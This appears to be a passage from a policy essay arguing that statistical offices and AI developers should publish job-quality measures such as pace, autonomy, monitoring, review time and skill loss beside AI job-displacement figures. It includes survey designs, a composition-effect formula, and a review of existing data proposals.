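| Instrument | Data it would produce | Who would see them |
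|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, as introduced | Layoffs, hires, unfilled positions and retraining because of AI | The Department of Labor, and the public in summary form |
| New York's layoff notices | Size of the layoff, and whether automation contributed | The state and the public |
| Platform Work Directive | Criteria for decisions, reasons for suspensions, average hours and income, evaluations of working conditions | Workers, their representatives and national authorities, depending on the data |
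| AI Act | Notices to workers, system logs, a register of products | Workers see the notices, regulators can obtain the logs, and the public can see the register |
| GDPR | A worker's own personal data | The worker, and regulators who investigate |
| Quality Jobs Act | Undecided | Undecided |
| US union contracts | Whatever the union negotiates | Usually the union and its members |

The American job-loss measures would give the public regular figures from employers, while most European information about working conditions would stay with workers, their representatives and regulators. There are good reasons to keep some of it private, since publishing it could reveal why a particular courier lost her account or help people evade a platform's exact fraud checks.

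Neither reason applies to company-wide totals, such as the number of suspensions and the share the company reversed. The United States already publishes injury rates for individual warehouses without naming the injured. Those figures let unions, senators and journalists test Amazon's claims about safety. Outsiders testing a platform's claims about fair treatment mostly have to rely on surveys and court cases.

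Even people who want better monitoring of AI tend to concentrate on jobs and money. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) reports that participants in a Brussels workshop chose four priority indicators: vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in the structure of firms, and labour's share of national income. None of the four describes working conditions. The article also argues that AI companies should have to give researchers access to their usage data, which would help to check what employers and workers say about adoption. Usage data could show that staff send prompts at ten in the evening, but not whether they are working a long day or an evening shift.

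## A set of measures to publish beside displacement

Statistical offices could publish ten measures of job quality beside their figures on jobs and layoffs. Together these would show most of the changes that job counts missed in call centres, warehouses, offices and hospitals. Three of the ten already exist, at least partly, in official American statistics. Eurofound's survey of working conditions covers another four, and the remaining three would be new.

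| Measure | Definition | Source | How often | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Average pay per hour, after inflation | Payroll records | Monthly | Rises when low-paid jobs disappear | Official in the US |
| Schedule predictability | Share of workers who know their hours two weeks ahead and then work those hours | Worker survey | Yearly | People forget small changes | Similar questions in Eurofound's survey |
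| Pace and workload | Share who work at high speed or to tight deadlines most of the time | Worker survey | Yearly | People judge their pace against colleagues' | In Eurofound's survey |
| Autonomy | Share who can change the order, method or pace of their tasks | Worker survey | Yearly | Freedom on paper may mean little under a high target | In Eurofound's survey |
| Monitoring | Share whose pace or performance software tracks or scores | Worker survey | Yearly | Workers may not know | Partly in Eurofound's survey |
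| Contestability | Share of reviewed scores that a manager changes, and days taken | Employers' records | Yearly | Few workers may know they can appeal | New |
| Unaided skill and training | Teams' results without AI, and hours of paid training | Tests and employers' records | Every two years | Expensive, and unreliable for individuals | Unaided tests are new |
| Injury and exhaustion | Injuries per 100 full-time workers, and share exhausted after most working days | Employers' records and worker survey | Yearly | Injuries appear late, and some go unrecorded | Injuries are official in the US |
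| Voice before adoption | Share whose employer asked their views before choosing new software | Worker survey | Yearly | A token meeting may count | New |
| Quits | Resignations per 100 employees | Employer survey | Monthly | Fall when other jobs are scarce | Official in the US |

A statistical office that can add only three survey questions should ask about pace, autonomy and monitoring, because software often changes them and payroll records don't cover them. Eurofound has already tested such questions in dozens of countries, so other offices could copy its wording. They should publish each measure separately, as Eurofound does.

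The survey should also ask separately whether the worker uses AI tools and whether software sets the worker's hours, instructions or pace, or scores the results. Most European chatbot users said AI made their work easier, while workers whose pace was controlled by software tended to report more stress. A single question about "AI at work" would mix the two groups.

Some of the measures are easy to misread on their own. A low quit rate could mean that people like their jobs or that they can't find others. If exhaustion is rising while quits are falling, the second explanation is more likely.

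Sample size limits how much detail a survey can give. If 60,000 workers answered and 1% of them were in customer support, the results for that occupation would come from 600 people. A figure of 50% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a year-to-year change would have a margin of nearly 6. To detect a smaller change, the office would have to combine several years or similar occupations.

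### When bad jobs disappear

Because of the composition effect, average job quality can rise while every remaining job gets worse. A short formula separates this effect from change within jobs:

ΔQ = Σ(average share × change in quality) + Σ(average quality × change in share)

ΔQ is the change in average quality, and Σ means the sum over all job types. A type's share is its proportion of all jobs. Within the sums, "average" means the midpoint between the before and after figures. The first sum gives the change within jobs, and the second gives the composition effect.

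Suppose an economy has 60 jobs that score 70 out of 100 for quality and 40 jobs that score 40. Twenty of the lower-scoring jobs then disappear, and the score of every remaining job falls by 2 points.

| | Better jobs | Worse jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 jobs, score 70 | 40 jobs, score 40 | 100 jobs, average 58 |
| After | 60 jobs, score 68 | 20 jobs, score 38 | 80 jobs, average 60.5 |
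| Change within jobs | 0.675 × −2 = −1.35 | 0.325 × −2 = −0.65 | −2 |
| Composition effect | 69 × 0.15 = +10.35 | 39 × −0.15 = −5.85 | +4.5 |

The average rises by 2.5 points, although nobody's job has improved and 20 people have lost theirs. A government that published only this average could claim that jobs had improved, while employment figures alone would show 20 jobs lost and 80 preserved but miss the decline in the quality of those 80. Statistical offices therefore need to publish quality and displacement together, and to separate the change in quality within the remaining jobs from the change in the average caused by job losses.

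The composition effect can also make the average overstate how much the remaining jobs have worsened. If 20 of the better jobs had vanished instead, the average would have dropped by 5 points, and only 2 of those points would have come from changes within jobs. This could easily happen with AI, which can do many of the tasks in well-paid office work.

The formula works only if the job types are narrow enough. If the office put all 100 jobs in one group called "office work", no shares could change, and the whole 2.5-point rise would look like an improvement within jobs. Following the same workers avoids this problem, because each of the 80 who stayed would report a 2-point fall. The office should also keep interviewing the other 20, since neither part of the formula covers what happens to them.

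### What existing proposals would collect

Several American groups want better data on AI and work, but few ask for data on working conditions. *AI and the Future of Work* is a preliminary report by a task force that the nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) runs with the chipmaker Nvidia. Senator Mark Warner, who co-sponsored the bill on reporting AI layoffs, is one of the task force's chairs. The SCSP report argues that AI changes the tasks within jobs long before it changes employment totals, so existing statistics understate how fast work is changing. The early signs it proposes tracking are mainly changes in hiring and in the skills employers demand.

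Kertai (2026) makes a similar case in *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. He wants official surveys to record which tasks AI changes, who has access to it, how employers govern its use and whether staff get training. He also wants surveys of workers, because many start using AI before their employer does. In his example, a marketing analyst has AI draft a report and spends the time saved on more tasks. Kertai's survey would record her new tasks, but not whether she now has to rush or work in the evening.

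The most detailed plan is *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, by Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, another think tank. Most of its eleven recommendations build on surveys and records the US government already has. Goldschlag would add questions about AI to the monthly employer survey that counts job openings, hires, quits and layoffs, and to the monthly household survey. He would also link firms' answers about AI to records of their employees' earnings.

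Goldschlag's plan is meant to track demand for labour, but it would also produce two of the ten measures, pay and quits, for firms that use AI. If quits rose at those firms but not at similar firms that don't use AI, work there might have got worse, or staff might have learned skills that other employers wanted. A few questions in the household survey about pace of work and autonomy would help show which.

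Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) include a monthly dashboard, based on payroll records from 25,000 firms, that tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. The lab also follows 12 signs of economic transformation, such as the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and collects surveys of AI adoption. None of these measures job quality, but payroll records contain pay, so the lab could probably add earnings for the same age and exposure groups with little extra work.

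| Proposal or project | Main data | Which of the ten measures it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kertai (ITIF) | Task changes, access to AI, governance and training | Training |
| Goldschlag (Economic Innovation Group) | AI use, linked to hiring, earnings and departures | Pay and quits |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Employment by age and exposure, economic indicators and AI adoption | None |

The AI company Anthropic (2026) asks about more aspects of job quality than any of them. It surveyed users of its Claude models about how they expected AI to affect six things over the next year: their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, sense of meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. It then linked about 9,700 people's answers to data on how they used Claude. People who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic on all six than those who worked through tasks with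 it.

These are expectations, however, and people who like AI may be both more hopeful and more willing to delegate. The sample is also unusual, since around 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. A statistical office could ask a random sample the same six questions, but about changes over the past year instead of expectations.

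### How to find out whether AI caused a change

A staggered rollout, like the one that tested the AI assistant for support agents, is the best test most employers could run. A company that plans to give 40 teams a new tool can draw lots to decide which teams get it first. It can survey everyone about pace, autonomy and exhaustion before the first team starts, then repeat the questions every three months. Every team gets the tool eventually, so managers don't have to deny it to anyone for the sake of research.

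The company needs enough staff to detect a change. Suppose exhaustion scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and people's scores in two surveys have a correlation of 0.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change, the company needs about 200 people with the tool and 200 without it. Detecting a 2-point change would take about 1,250 in each group. The company needs more people if whole teams get the tool together, because teammates share a manager and a workload. Small firms could run the same survey and combine their results.

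Surveying the same people each time lets the company detect the 5-point change with 200 people in each group, rather than the 500 or so it would need with new people in every round.

Repeat surveys do not remove the bias that arises when workers choose whether and when to use AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the same Anthropic employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that the study compared 192 engineers who had adopted AI agents with 74 who had not. The researchers acknowledge that the timing of adoption was not random. An engineer may start using agents just as a large project begins, and the project could raise both her output and her stress.

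Government records could extend this kind of research to the whole economy. Under Goldschlag's plan, a firm would say in a survey whether it uses AI, and the Census Bureau would match the answer to the unemployment insurance records of the firm's employees. Researchers could then compare hiring, earnings and departures at firms that use AI and firms that don't. If the survey also recorded when each firm started using AI, researchers could compare the same workers before and after. Research in Denmark has already shown that such records add a lot to a survey.

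In most American states, the records include quarterly earnings but not hours, so a rise in earnings could mean higher hourly pay or more hours of work. They also rarely include occupations, although Washington State now requires employers to report them. For other states, Goldschlag suggests taking occupations from tax returns. Researchers would still need a survey to learn about the pace of work or workers' autonomy, ideally one they could link to the same records.

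Questions about AI use also need stable wording. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from whether firms used AI to produce goods and services to whether they used it in any business function. According to Goldschlag, the share that said yes rose from 10% to 17%. A researcher who missed the change might mistake the increase for new adoption and look for its effects on workers. When an office has to update a question, it should ask half the sample the old version and half the new one for at least one round.

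Asking employers what AI has done to their workforce can't replace these measures for long. Goldschlag thinks their answers are useful early on but become less reliable the longer a firm has used AI, because the firm makes other changes at the same time. Workers face the same difficulty, since after three years few could say how tired they would have been without AI.

Occupation is also becoming a weaker guide to the tasks people do. *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Chin and Richmond, 2026), found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. Among messages about tasks specific to some occupation, the share was 43.5%. An exposure score based on a product manager's usual tasks would miss the code she now writes, so surveys should ask people which tasks they have gained and lost.

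### What AI developers and evaluators could test

Companies that build AI and outside evaluators usually measure whether a model can complete a task. They could also measure what the task is like for the person who works with the model.

The Human Agency Scale, developed at Stanford, is a useful starting point. It rates how much human involvement a task needs (Shao, Zope and colleagues, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025).

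| Level | Human involvement |
|---|---|
| H1 | None, because the AI handles the whole task |
| H2 | A little, to get the best result |
| H3 | An equal partnership that does better than either alone |
| H4 | Substantial, because the AI can't complete the task without human input |
| H5 | Continuous, because the AI can't function without it |

The researchers asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations to rate tasks they knew well, and 52 AI experts to rate the same 844 tasks. Workers put the level of human involvement higher than experts did for 47.5% of tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9%. For 46.1% of tasks, workers were broadly in favour of having AI do the whole thing, mostly to free time for more valuable work. They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed.

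Shao and colleagues describe the ratings as the level of involvement workers want, but they asked workers how much collaboration the task would need to be done effectively. A worker may rate a task H4 because she wants to keep it or because she doubts that AI can do it. The gap between workers and experts could therefore reflect different beliefs about AI as much as different wishes. The ratings also date from early 2025, and AI agents can do far more now. Researchers running a new survey should ask separately how much involvement a task needs and how much the worker would like.

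The scale also doesn't distinguish a good role from a bad one, and its creators say that higher levels are not always better. Someone who directs an AI through a difficult design and someone who approves its output every 30 seconds could both be at H5. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* makes a distinction that would help, between jobs in which AI does most of the routine tasks and people mainly validate the results, and jobs in which people lead and AI assists them.

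**Who decides and who checks.** For each task, a developer could record who chooses the goal, who picks the method, who checks the result and who can overrule whom. AI companies already collect some of this. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) began publishing estimates of how much autonomy users give Claude, the skills involved and the task's complexity. By June it was rating the AI's autonomy from 1 to 5, and its coding tool scored 0.37 points higher on average than its other apps, mostly because people delegated more of the work on the same kinds of task. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the other apps but a single instruction in the coding tool.

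Workers don't necessarily lose autonomy when an AI gains it. A person who chooses to delegate a dull task keeps control of her day, but she may lose that control if her employer requires her to approve an AI's decisions. The company can't distinguish these cases from usage data, so it would have to ask the workers.

**Review time per task.** Developers could also measure how long people spend reading, correcting and redoing the AI's work. Suppose an analyst takes an hour to write a report. An AI can draft it almost instantly, but she spends 25 minutes checking each draft. One draft in five is so poor that she then writes the report herself, so each report takes her 37 minutes on average.

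| | Without AI | AI succeeds 80% of the time | AI succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per report | 60 minutes | 37 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Reports in an eight-hour day | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| Share of the day spent checking drafts | 0% | 68% | 89% |

A standard benchmark would report only the success rates. The factor in the last row turns a writing job into a checking job, and it gets worse as the AI improves unless the analyst can safely check less or her employer lets her stop earlier.

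Anthropic itself shows signs of this. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents write. The estimate is based on the average length of the agents' output, so it doesn't show how much people actually read (Hochstein 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). According to the Korean summary, the share of work devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. The typical employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*).

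The company's researchers describe human attention as the bottleneck, because agents spend much of their time waiting for people. Hochstein points out that they don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The question matters because a manager who treats an idle agent as waste has a reason to rush the person it is waiting for. Developers should therefore report review time as a demand on the worker, not as a delay to eliminate.

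**Skill after assisted use.** A developer could run a longer version of the programming experiment, in which learners use a new tool for several weeks before the test. Self-reports are a poor substitute for such a test. In Anthropic's survey, 68% of users said they learned more with AI, but the company accepts that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Some of its engineers said they could now work in more areas but worried about losing the deeper knowledge they need to write and judge code.

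| Test | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides and who checks | Observers record each decision in a trial with paid workers | Logs show how often people edit, reject or approve output, and a survey asks whether they had a choice |
| Review time per task | Workers complete the same tasks with and without the AI | Customers' staff report time spent checking, including other people's AI output |
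| Skill after assisted use | Learners take a test without AI after several weeks | The same people take another test after a year |

Tests before release could influence the design. If learners who receive complete answers do worse than those who receive explanations, the developer could make explanations the default in products for trainees. Tests after release matter more for understanding what the job becomes, because employers often rearrange work around AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found reduced hiring but few layoffs. It also found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. A trial of a single task can't predict how a company will reorganise roles or whether it will raise its targets.

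AI companies have an interest in the results. OpenAI presents its Signals project, which publishes data on how people use ChatGPT, as a neutral reference point for policymakers, but OpenAI chooses what to count. Goldschlag recommends that AI companies use a common method for such data and share more of it with statistical agencies. Outside evaluators should also run some of the skill tests, since a developer would have reason not to publish evidence that its product makes people worse at their jobs.

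### Gaming, privacy and cost

Employers will try to improve any figure that affects their reputation, and sometimes the figure will improve when the job does not. A shop could publish its rota two weeks ahead and then change it every Monday, so the measure of predictability counts the hours people actually work. A warehouse can lower its lost-time injury rate by giving injured workers lighter duties instead of time off, so that rate needs to appear beside the rate for all recorded injuries.

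Contestability is especially easy to distort. If call-centre managers became stricter and changed only 20 of every 100 challenged scores instead of 60, the software would look more accurate. An independent reviewer should therefore do the random checks that show how many scores are wrong. Governments and employers should also not tie managers' bonuses to survey results, because a manager whose bonus depends on low exhaustion may pressure staff to say they feel fine.

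Measuring job quality can become a form of monitoring. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks that*, reports Anthropic's warning that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. An employer that counts each person's prompts to study AI's effects could easily add to that feeling. Shao and colleagues warn that some workers may hold back honest answers because they fear surveillance or losing their job. An outside body should collect the answers, and the employer should never see individual replies.

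Averages can also reveal one person's answers. Suppose a team of 12 has an average exhaustion score of 50. One person leaves, the others give the same answers as before, and the new average is 47. Anyone with both averages can work out that the person who left scored 83 (12 × 50 − 11 × 47). Publishing results only for large groups, and less often, makes individual scores harder to work out but provides less detail. Goldschlag notes that the Census Bureau withholds about 28% of the state-level figures in its fortnightly business survey to protect confidentiality.

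Kertai objects to new reporting requirements, and paperwork does cost a small firm more per employee than a large one. But most of the ten measures need no new reports from employers. Pay, quits and injuries already come from existing surveys and records. Workers would answer one question each on schedules, pace, autonomy, monitoring, exhaustion and voice. Four more questions about AI and software would bring the total to ten, which would take just over three minutes at 20 seconds each.

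Measuring contestability requires data only from employers that use software to score or discipline staff. The software could record most of the figures automatically, and governments could exempt small firms and require suppliers to build the reporting into their products. Unaided skill would cost the most to measure. Governments should pay for those tests in a sample of workplaces, starting with occupations such as medicine, where people can be injured if workers lose a skill.
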